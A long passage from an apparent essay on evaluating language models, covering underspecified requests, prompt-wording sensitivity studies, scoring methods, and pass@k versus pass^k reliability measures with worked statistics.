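These results support much of Timothy B. Lee's comparison, quoted by Willison, between prompting a model and managing an employee. A manager wouldn't expect a new employee to build a client's software from a vague paragraph, and Upwork's human freelancers didn't manage it either. In the original conversations where requirements emerged after the first request, on average about 31% of them emerged after the first quarter of the conversation. The models in Li and colleagues' study had to finish their questions before they started building, so in this respect they were worse off than a freelancer.

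In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (2026), the programmer Edward Yang considers what an agent should do when someone asks for a simple calculator program. Most users would be baffled if it also built automated tests, crash reporting and usage tracking. But if the calculator is for public release, leaving out the tests would be negligent. A senior engineer is expected to work out what the situation requires, even when nobody mentions it, while a helpful assistant's first duty is to follow instructions.

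On the first day, even a very senior engineer can't tell what a request left out. Someone newly hired to lead a large project would begin by reading code and documents, talking to people and doing small starter tasks. But users would find it odd if a coding agent asked about partner teams or the company's priorities for the half-year. If Edward Yang is right, models fall short of senior engineers partly because users don't want them to behave that way.

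He sees three ways for a model to get the context it needs. The user can write it all down, but must do so again for every project. The user can instead tell the model how to gather context, which is more reusable but may require the model to talk to people. Or the model can work on the project for a long time and learn as it goes, as an engineer would.

The employee comparison is less helpful to the defenders on the question of who discovers what a request left out. A manager has to brief a senior engineer but doesn't have to anticipate everything the engineer will need, because finding that out is part of the engineer's job. The models that Trinh and colleagues tested could also have found out what was missing, but mostly didn't. In an October 2025 interview that Willison quoted, Andrej Karpathy said an agent should be like an employee or intern one would hire, and that the agents of the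 time couldn't do such a person's work. He later attributed many agent failures to the user's lack of skill.

### What the prompter has to know

Sean Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs reward expertise*, argues that the most important skill in prompting is knowledge of the subject. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao's conversation with ChatGPT about the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a map built from polynomials can be undone by another such map. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in July 2026 (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*), and Tao wanted to understand it.

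Tao's messages were short. He picked out the useful idea from a long reply, suggested other approaches and almost never took the model's advice about what to do next. When a reply seemed wrong, he might say "this looks more complex than I was hoping for". Goedecke, a software engineer, says he could not have got the same results even with unlimited use of the model. Someone who didn't know the mathematics could copy Tao's tone but couldn't tell which replies were too complex.

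Goedecke believes that the information is already in the model but that it takes a very smart person to get it out. This would help anyone trying to find out what models can do, but it weakens the claim that they only need better instructions. If only an expert can write the instructions, part of the ability lies in the expert. Still, Tao was using the conversation to work something out, so he can't simply have supplied the answer. Similarly, a professor who guides a student's research contributes judgement without knowing the result in advance, and the student still does part of the work. We can't tell from the conversation how well the model would have done with a less expert partner.

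The need for expertise also affects quite ordinary questions. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected the queries that three junior researchers put to a research agent over two weeks. They found 176 cases in which the researcher's final query contained information that the first had lacked:

- Limits on the question, such as a place or period, were missing in 45% of cases.
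- Precise technical terms were missing in 37%.
- Preferences about the answer, such as which things to compare, were missing in 33%.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from test questions and gave them to three agents. Vague limits and terms usually lowered the scores substantially, while missing preferences mattered less. The agents' citations still supported their claims, so a reader could easily have missed that a report answered the wrong question. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did, they tended to state an assumption and carry on, and those answers often lost more quality than the others. Wen and colleagues suggest that the missing information in those questions may have been harder to guess.

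In one test question, "pain relievers" replaced "non-aspirin NSAIDs", the name of a class of drugs. A user who has never heard of NSAIDs can't supply that term, however carefully they write. They wouldn't need it with a pharmacist, who would know it and could ask what they were taking. The comparison with employees leaves out that people often hire experts because they don't know enough to give detailed instructions themselves.

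### Learning on the job

An employee also needs less briefing over time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours building tools with language models for jobs such as tidying transcripts, and rated the models five out of ten. He wrote that they might start out better than an average person, but they didn't improve with practice as his human editors had.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing notes for the next, who has to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. Nobody will learn the saxophone that way, however good the notes become. He found that models improved within a session. After he rewrote a few bad paragraphs and showed them the results, their suggestions for the next one could be good. But they lost this understanding when the session ended, and a written summary preserved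 only part of it. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

Having to repeat instructions to a model doesn't refute the claim that instructions are all it needs, since they can be saved in a file and reused. Patel's argument is a stronger objection where employees learn something from practice that nobody can put into words, because no prompt could contain it.

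In a reply to Patel, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned how fundamental this difference is. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and that developers could train models on their work in much the same way. Models were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples, but he considered these differences of degree. Patel gave even odds that models would learn on the job as well as people by 2032. In another reply, a writer of the *AI 2027* scenario gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028.

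By late 2026, models had better memory, but there was little evidence that they could learn in the way Patel described. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on puzzles when its reasoning was preserved, but this helped it continue a task rather than get better at a job over months. In January, Edward Yang still described continual learning as unsolved. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether personal agents remember how their users like to work, and in some cases remembering wasn't enough. One agent correctly chose to hide its reasoning from a user who didn't want to see it, then included three reasons in its reply. It isn't clear that repeating the preference would have helped, since the agent had already selected it.

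### Sorting the added sentences

Someone revising a prompt can add a missing fact, the goal, a method or a hint at the answer. Only facts and goals fill in what the request left out. A method or a hint may still lead the model to the right answer, but the person who adds it is doing part of the model's work.

One of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios shows the difference. A user asks an agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can wear one each and listen to a podcast. Stereo sends different sound to each ear, and the phone's balance favours one side. To pass, the agent must connect the AirPods, switch to mono so that both earbuds carry everything, centre the balance and make sure the podcast is playing. Suppose an agent merely connects the AirPods, and its defender proposes these additions:

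| Added sentence | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| "The sound balance on my phone is off-centre." | Missing fact | Describes the situation |
| "We both want to hear everything equally well." | Goal | Says what counts as success |
| "Check the audio settings before you press play." | Method | Tells the agent how to find the problem |
| "Remember that stereo splits the sound between the earbuds." | Hint | Does the key piece of reasoning |

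The defender should first try the prompt with only the fact and the goal. If the agent now succeeds reliably, the earlier failure may have come from the request. If it succeeds only with the third sentence added, it could do the job but didn't think to look. If it also needs the fourth, the user has noticed the problem for it.

Adding facts or goals to a request repairs it only if a reasonable person would have needed them. The agent could have read the balance in the phone's settings, and two people who share earbuds obviously both want to hear the podcast. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also include a run in which a model did everything correctly from the original request. This is good evidence that the request was sufficient for a capable agent, but a trial with people would be needed to show how many of them would think of the mono setting.

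The same distinction changes what some earlier results mean. "Let's think step by step" is a method, so GPT-3's improvement with it doesn't show that the problems were badly worded. The full requirements in Li and colleagues' study described what the software had to do, without telling the agent how to build it or revealing the tests or a finished solution. The rise from 6% to 75% therefore measures the effect of what the original requests left out.

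Some sentences belong to more than one kind. Tao's remark about complexity states a goal, but because it comes from Tao, it also hints that a simpler account exists. One way to limit such hints is to have someone who knows the situation but not the right answer write the additions before seeing what the model got wrong. That person can still say what they have and want, but can't steer the model towards a solution they don't know.

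## Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

Sometimes a model gets a question wrong, then gets it right when the user rewords it. If the new wording adds no fact, goal, method or hint, the first request was just as complete, and the model still failed on it. The correct answer shows that the model could find it, unless it guessed. Researchers use the term prompt sensitivity for how much answers or scores change when the wording or format changes but the meaning does not.

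### How researchers measure it

A researcher writes several versions of a prompt, checks that they mean the same thing, and tests the model on the same questions with each one. Every version needs several runs, because the same prompt can yield different answers. The researcher then reports the mean score, the worst score, and the spread, which is the best score minus the worst. Users who word their requests in an ordinary way can expect the mean score, while an unlucky user gets the worst.

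Scores would vary between wordings even if wording had no effect. Suppose a researcher tries ten wordings once each on 100 questions, and the model has a 70% chance of getting any question right, whatever the wording. The expected score for each wording is 70%, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6 points. The highest and lowest of ten such scores are on average about 3.1 standard deviations, or 14 points, apart. Typically, the "best" wording would score about 77% and the "worst" about 63%. Averaging ten runs of each wording would shrink the expected gap to about 4.5 points.

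The example assumes that chance affects whether the model gets each question right. If the model always got the same 70 questions right and the same 30 wrong, its score on those questions would not vary by chance. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

The 77% wording will score about 70% next time, because its extra seven points were luck. Even when wording does matter, the highest of ten scores is usually inflated by luck. Running the same questions again would remove that luck, but the winning wording might still happen to suit those particular questions, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

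Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, using three prompts. The first gave only the question, the second described an expert with a step-by-step method, and the third asked for only the letter of the answer. On 77 questions, a small model built to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 53%, 60% and 70%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010), but with eight models there was about an 8% chance that at least one would show a result this significant by luck. On 1,037 other questions, the same model scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

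### The early results

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt the same and changed only the formatting, such as colons, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by 76 points between formats, which is the best-known figure on prompt sensitivity but an extreme case. With ten formats per task, the median spread over 53 tasks and several models was 7.5 points.

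A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, which made comparisons between models unreliable. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points under a different format.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models with about 5,000 versions of the instructions for 39 tasks, on some 6.5 million instances. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% on average and raised that of a larger one by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with another.

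Mizrahi and colleagues tried most tasks in more than 150 wordings, with only 100 questions for each, so luck must have contributed to the highest and lowest scores. Luck can't explain all the variation, since a statistical test showed differences between wordings in 21 of 25 tasks. They recommended that developers of general models report a model's average score over many wordings, and that product developers compare models using each model's best wording. Product developers would need the retest on fresh questions.

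### The rigid-scoring objection

Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. If a program accepts only "B", a model that replies with the text of option B gets no credit, so a prompt that encourages fuller replies will appear to make the model worse. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities that a model gave to the permitted answers, rather than scoring its written replies.

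Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, scored seven models under 12 prompt templates, first with such rigid methods and then with another AI model as judge. The judge saw the correct answer and decided whether the reply matched it. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's score under the rigid method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four models also became far more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similarly steady results on a set of maths problems, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions.

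This is strong evidence that some early studies exaggerated how much scores depend on wording, but weaker evidence about single answers. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the replies to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The replies were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues present these figures as a sign of stability, but someone with a single question could reasonably see them differently, because rewording it might change whether the answer is right.

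*JudgeSense* (2026) responds to the rigid-scoring argument by pointing out that a model used as a judge can itself be sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judging prompts with the same meaning led GPT-4o-mini to prefer the same response on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking a reply against a known answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with a different model, their results hardly changed.

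### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked directly at single questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four tests, discarded rewordings that failed automatic checks of meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models. To limit randomness, they made the models always choose the most probable next fragment of text. These are the results for GPT-4.1, the strongest of the 13:

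| Test | Score with original wording | Average over all wordings | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% |

The averages moved little because gains and losses cancelled out. In the clearest case, a small Qwen 3 model scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and by majority vote across wordings, but the two methods disagreed on 23% of the questions.

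Some of the instability may come from faulty rewordings. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two versions asked exactly the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the test. On GSM8K, each of the 13 models averaged 3 to 7 points lower across the wordings than on the original problems. A few faulty rewordings could cause such a uniform drop, and so could the models having seen the original problems in training.

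Faghih and colleagues take a right answer under at least one wording as a sign of hidden knowledge, and right answers under every wording as a sign of reliable knowledge. Both measures depend heavily on the number of wordings. Imagine again a model with a 70% chance of answering correctly on every attempt, whatever the wording. Over ten wordings, it would almost certainly be right at least once (a measure like pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right), but it would be right all ten times on only about 3% of questions. A wide gap between the measures therefore doesn't prove that differences in wording caused it.

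To try to bring out the hidden knowledge, they also had models reword each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more right answers, but mostly because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

A researcher has to repeat each wording many times to separate its effect from chance. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times for each wording. One wording began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Politeness made almost no difference over the whole test, but it sometimes mattered a lot on single questions. GPT-4o scored 61 percentage points higher on one question when asked politely, and 63 points higher on another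 when ordered.

Meincke and colleagues selected the largest of 198 differences, which exaggerates them somewhat. But chance differences between two sets of 100 runs have a standard deviation of at most about 7 points, so gaps of 60 points can't be luck. Wording therefore changes the odds of a correct answer for some questions, though nobody could have predicted which ones politeness would affect.

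The same report shows how much the results depend on the standard for a pass. With the usual prompt for this test, GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly in all 100 runs and nearly half correctly in a majority of runs. Removing the instruction on answer format reduced the first share by 8.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the second. The answers varied between runs even though Meincke and colleagues had set the randomness to zero. Some of the flips that Faghih and colleagues found in OpenAI's models may therefore be due to this variation rather than to the change in wording.

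In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found much the same pattern in four models from two families. A single wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the particular pairing of wording and example. This makes it harder to blame failures on bad phrasing, because there is no generally better phrasing to recommend.

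### Newer models

In Ku's LSAT study, the choice of prompt hardly changed the scores. On the 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% under all three prompts, and none of the six larger models varied by more than 0.8 points. Scores this close to 100% had little room to rise. The two small models, which scored around 57% and 63%, could have moved much further in either direction, but they varied by no more than 1.5 points. Ku's prompts differed in more than wording, since one prescribed a method and another forbade any explanation in the reply. If changes that large had so little effect, politer or plainer phrasing would probably have less.

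Ku's other experiment, which shuffled the answer options, did keep the meaning. The small models switched between right and wrong on 25–30% of the questions, about equally often in each direction. The larger ones switched on 0.5–6.2%. The small models also gave varying answers when Ku repeated a question unchanged, so the order of the options probably didn't cause most of their switches.

Other recent results are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models whether they would attend first to a living being or to an object. Rewording 262 of these questions did not reliably shift the totals, though opposite changes on individual questions could have cancelled out. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature on another planet and scored how unfamiliar the results were. It ranked the models under six wordings, and the median correlation between pairs of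 rankings was 0.75, with a low of 0.58. Each model gave only ten responses to each new wording, so some of the differences between rankings will be due to chance.

Longer reasoning may not remove this sensitivity to wording. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models became more consistent with size and with reasoning turned on, but still changed many answers. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score actions against a written instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the instruction's wording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

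### When a rewording changes the question

Some of the largest effects come from prompts that don't quite mean the same thing. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told 31 models something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. They recorded whether each model answered from memory (Warsaw) or from the prompt (London). Changing the form of the question moved the share of answers from memory by as much as 95 points. That largest change was in Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

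This experiment measures which source a model relies on, not how accurate it is. Warsaw is the correct answer, but a user who has just stated otherwise may want the model to accept that statement, as in a story or when a fact has changed since training. "Of course" also suggests that the answer is common knowledge. The experiment shows that small cues can determine how a model interprets an ambiguous request, but it doesn't measure how often rewording a clear question makes the answer wrong.

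In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes and asked for the 20 most promising. Over ten runs of the same prompt, each model's list hardly changed. Between two versions of the prompt, GPT-5.2's lists had 17 genes in common, Gemini's had three, and Claude's were identical. So a user can't infer from ten matching answers to one prompt what another prompt would produce.

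The first version told the models to weigh the size of each gene's effect together with the statistical evidence, while the second told them to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. Riasat describes these as variants of one task that differ slightly in emphasis, but a statistician would probably have changed the list too. Gemini may have been following the new instruction, in which case Claude was wrong to stay perfectly consistent.

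*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) treats shifts of this kind separately. For example, a prompt that stresses contradictions can make a model judge the same two sentences by a different criterion. To distinguish such shifts from the effects of wording alone, a researcher can ask whether a competent person would do the same thing under both prompts.

A medical study shows why that check matters. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that models mostly coped with synonyms but often failed when sentences were rearranged. In one example, the diagnosis for a smoker with a chronic cough changed from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs when the description was reordered. But the automatic method for swapping terms could replace "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (an instrument).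 The models were also old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the study is weak evidence about the systems that doctors might use now.

### Why wording matters at all

A model turns the words of a question into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers before it predicts the next fragment of text, without first reducing the question to its meaning. Two wordings of the same question therefore start as different numbers. Training to predict text creates no general pressure to merge them because, as Lampinen argued, a prompt's wording also gives clues about what kind of text it comes from.

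Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured the distance between the lists of numbers that represent two prompts with the same meaning inside small language models of up to 4 billion parameters. The lists moved further apart as the models processed the prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost zero to about 70 across the layers. An image classifier tends to do the opposite, bringing pictures of the same kind of thing closer together as it processes them.

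Liu and Chu connect this distance to the answer with an approximate inequality:

|change in log probability| ≤ steepness × distance

Steepness here means how fast the log probability of the answer changes as the internal numbers change. If the steepness is 0.01 and the distance is 70, the log probability can change by up to 0.7, enough to double or halve the probability. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so the actual change may be much smaller. It also relies on an approximation that works when the internal numbers for the two prompts are close together, and that is doubtful if the model's processing moves them far apart. When Liu and Chu forced the internal numbers to match at one layer, sensitivity fell. That supports their account, although making the internal numbers more alike was likely to make the answers more alike anyway.

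When two answers are nearly tied, a small change in probability is enough to change which one the model gives. If the right answer leads by 52% to 48% and a new wording takes three points from it, the wrong one now leads by 51% to 49%. A model that always picks the more probable answer will go from always being right on that question to always being wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that the second prompt mainly caused inconsistency on questions that had been borderline under the first.

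Training can make a model's answers depend less on wording. Sadrieh found that when a model is trained on several wordings of the same instruction, at least two of them push in opposite directions on 57% of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training averages these pushes, which cancels about a fifth of their total size. For each parameter, Sadrieh's methods find the direction in which most wordings push and keep only the pushes in that direction. When training could change all of a model's parameters, this nearly halved the variability on individual examples with little loss of accuracy. Other methods, including training on more wordings, raised scores but did not reliably make the models more consistent. If the same requests get more consistent answers after such training, the inconsistency was a weakness of the model and not of the requests.

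### Wording effects in people

People's reasoning can also depend heavily on how a problem is presented. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule, and only about one in ten gives the right answer, A and 7. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox changed the rule to one about beer and the legal drinking age, and about three quarters of their subjects got it right.

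In another famous problem, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. In one version, 85% of people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be true. When Klaus Fiedler asked instead how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description, only about a fifth made the mistake.

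These effects are larger than most of the changes in average score that Faghih and colleagues found in models. But we can see why both new versions help. The drinking rule replaces an abstract puzzle with a familiar situation, and the question about 100 people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other. No similar reason explains why GPT-4o answered one science question far better when ordered to and another far better when asked politely.

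Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether wording affects models in the same ways as people. Survey researchers know that people's answers shift when a question invites agreement, when "forbid" replaces "not allow", or when the order of the options changes, but barely change when a question contains typing errors. The team made 2,578 pairs of survey questions covering both kinds of change and drew 50 answers to each question from nine models.

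No model matched the human pattern across all five kinds of bias, and typing errors significantly shifted every model's answers. Models trained on human feedback showed less of the human biases than their base versions did, but were more sensitive to typing errors. The models were versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The human results came from earlier studies that used other questions, so the comparison is loose. The findings still count against the reply that people are sensitive to wording too, because these models reacted to changes that people ignore.

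For a closer comparison, researchers could give each of Faghih and colleagues' rewordings to a separate group of people. The share of right answers in each group would show whether a rewording that leads a model to answer wrongly also makes the question harder for people.

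## Asking the same question many times

Asking a question once in each wording cannot show that the wording mattered. Pedro (2025), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations*, told GPT-4o's voice model that Sally has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, and asked how many sisters Sally has. The model answered two after an exchange of greetings, but gave the right answer, one, when Pedro skipped them. He found this concerning, but he would have needed repeated runs to rule out chance. Repeated runs can also help show whether a model lacks an ability or uses it unreliably.

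### Two ways to score repeated runs

While pass@k requires only one right answer in k attempts, pass^k is the chance that all k are right. If a model has a chance p of solving a task and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a whole test, researchers work out the measure for each task and then take the average. The order matters, because models with the same average score can behave very differently. Suppose model A has a 20% chance of solving every task, while model B always solves one task in five and never solves the rest:

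| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Pass@10 | 89% | 20% |
| Pass^10 | 0.00001% | 20% |

A's pass@10 is 1 − 0.8^10, and its pass^10 is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Repetition changes nothing for B.

This suggests that A can do every task but seldom does, and that B can't do four-fifths of them. A user who can recognise a right answer is better off asking A repeatedly until it gives one. If the user has to act on the first answer, both models will give the same number of right answers, but the user can learn which tasks to trust B with.

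In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate both measures from a batch of runs. If a model succeeds in two runs out of ten, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only failures. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Only one of the 45 possible pairs consists of two successes, so pass^2 is about 2%.

Showing that a model is highly reliable takes many runs. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting ten out of ten, so ten right answers in a row to the car wash question would not rule out a 5% error rate.

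### Luck and guessing

A model with no relevant ability can also behave like A or B. On a test with five options per question, a model that guesses at random has a 20% chance of being right on every question, like A. A model that always picks the third option is right every time on about a fifth of the questions and never on the others, like B. Shuffling the options, as Ku did with the law school test, would reveal that a model always picks the third one.

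Random guessing between two options gets at least one right answer in ten tries 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5^10). With four options, it does so 94% of the time. A pass@10 score on a multiple-choice test therefore means little without these baselines. Pass^10 is much harder to reach by luck, since guessing between two options has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten tries right.

B's failures may not show a missing ability either, because a model can misread a vague request the same way on every run, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the list of numbers.

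Questions without answer options are harder to guess correctly, but a rare success still proves little. On a web forum, someone asked GPT-4o to multiply 382 by 4837 without writing out any working. A short prompt got no right answers in 4,000 runs. A longer prompt, which told the model to think about the problem secretly, got one right answer in 1,000 runs. The tester then ran the longer prompt another 5,000 times and got none. A true success rate of one in 1,000 would produce 5,000 failures in a row less than 1% of the time.

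Partial knowledge could easily have produced that one success. The answer is 1,847,734. If a model estimated the first three digits and knew that the last must be 4, because 2 × 7 ends in 4, it would have to guess only the three digits in between. It would get them right about once in 1,000 tries. Another prompt in the same discussion got ten right answers in 1,000 runs, which would be much harder to explain this way.

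With unlimited attempts, any model that gives every possible text some probability will answer every question correctly at least once. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) makes this point, and its title alludes to the monkeys who would eventually type Shakespeare. A high pass@k is therefore evidence of ability only if k is too small for luck to explain the score.

### What extra attempts add

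Brown and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. For several models, each tenfold increase in attempts let them solve about the same number of additional problems.

On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. All eight models in the Pythia family solved none even with 10,000 attempts, which is about as clear a sign of a missing ability as repeated runs of one prompt can give. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models' training included too little code.

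A model can also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and a grader who checks only the final number won't notice. Brown and colleagues checked how common this was by reading 105 solutions to school word problems in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the official answer. The reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model rarely got right, 11 were sound and one was faulty. The other three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so the test counted the problem as one it couldn't solve.

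This check covered only one model and one set of problems. On harder maths problems, the tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since the answers to such problems are often small whole numbers.

Extra attempts still help current models with hard tasks. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on visual software engineering, including 29 tasks that involve games. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of these on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. If, like model A, it had the same chance of solving every task, its third attempt should have solved four or five of the remaining 12. It solved one, so it probably can't solve some of the remaining 11, at least with that prompt.

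These figures also give a rough idea of Astra's pass^2. If first and second attempts succeed equally often, pass^2 equals twice pass@1 minus pass@2, which is 2 × 37.9% − 58.6%, or about 17%. Astra would then solve only about one in six game tasks on both attempts, though 29 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

Other models are closer to model B. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) used two-part problems and counted a run as a success only if both answers were right. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 19.6% with one attempt to 38.4% with 128, whereas model A would have reached practically 100%. The ranking of the eight models also depended on the number of attempts, so the best model for a single attempt may not be the best for many.

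Training can move a model from A's pattern towards B's. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) explains that training a model to reason typically raises pass@1 but often lowers pass@k, perhaps because the model tries fewer approaches. It becomes more reliable on some problems but stops solving others it used to solve occasionally.

### Picking out the right answer

Pass@k assumes that someone can tell which attempt is right. The simplest substitute is majority voting, which runs the model several times and takes the most common answer. If a model is right 60% of the time on a two-option question, a vote over 11 runs will be right 75% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the vote will be right only 25% of the time, and more runs will make it worse. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as no single wrong answer gets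 more.

Voting therefore makes a model more reliable only on questions where the right answer is already its most common one. Brown and colleagues found that neither voting nor scoring the answers with another model improved results much beyond about 100 runs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the harder maths problems, going from 100 to 10,000 runs raised coverage (their name for pass@k) from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the best method of choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

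More recent studies vary in how much of the possible gain they capture. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) used a selector to compare GPT-5.4 nano's attempts to fix software. *PANINI-DR* (2026) took a majority vote among a research agent's answers, and *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) did the same with a small model's answers to geometry problems.

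| Study | One run | Any run right | Automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues | 67.0% | 79.0% (8 runs) | 76.4% |
| *PANINI-DR* | 55.5% | 70.0% (8 runs) | 64.7% |
| *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* | 35.9% | 79.4% (16 runs) | 42.9% |

A trained checker raised the geometry score to 53.4%, far below the 79.4% that a perfect checker would have reached. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), where models had to locate items on a screen, the best of eight attempts was 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the usual single answer. Automatically choosing the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. The correct location often came up only once or twice, so it looked like an outlier.

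Programmers can run tests on each attempt instead, but faulty programs sometimes pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this limits how reliable repeated attempts can be. For example, a weak model might have a 10% chance of writing a correct program on each attempt and a 5% chance of writing a faulty one that passes the tests. A user who keeps asking until a program passes would then get a correct one two-thirds of the time, however many attempts that takes. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt would be more reliable.

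To see whether this happens in practice, Stroebl and colleagues accepted or rejected programs using the original tests from a set of short programming tasks, then checked the accepted ones with more thorough tests. Weaker models had written more of the faulty programs that passed. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the researchers subtracted points for accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be the ones where false passes are common. If a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good, it was sometimes best not to use the weak model at all.

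A program that checks formal mathematical proofs doesn't have this problem, because it accepts only valid proofs. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such checker.

### Many versions of one task

Spreading the attempts over several wordings can also help. Suppose a model solves a task 40% of the time with one wording and never with another. A user who picks one of the two at random and tries it ten times has about a 50% chance of getting at least one right answer. Trying each wording five times raises that chance to 92%.

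*Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance* (Dalal, Segal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Variator that uses this effect. The model rewrites a task k times, changing the wording and even the story but not the underlying problem, and then answers each version once. In one example, a task about tiling a royal causeway became one about painting a spaceship.

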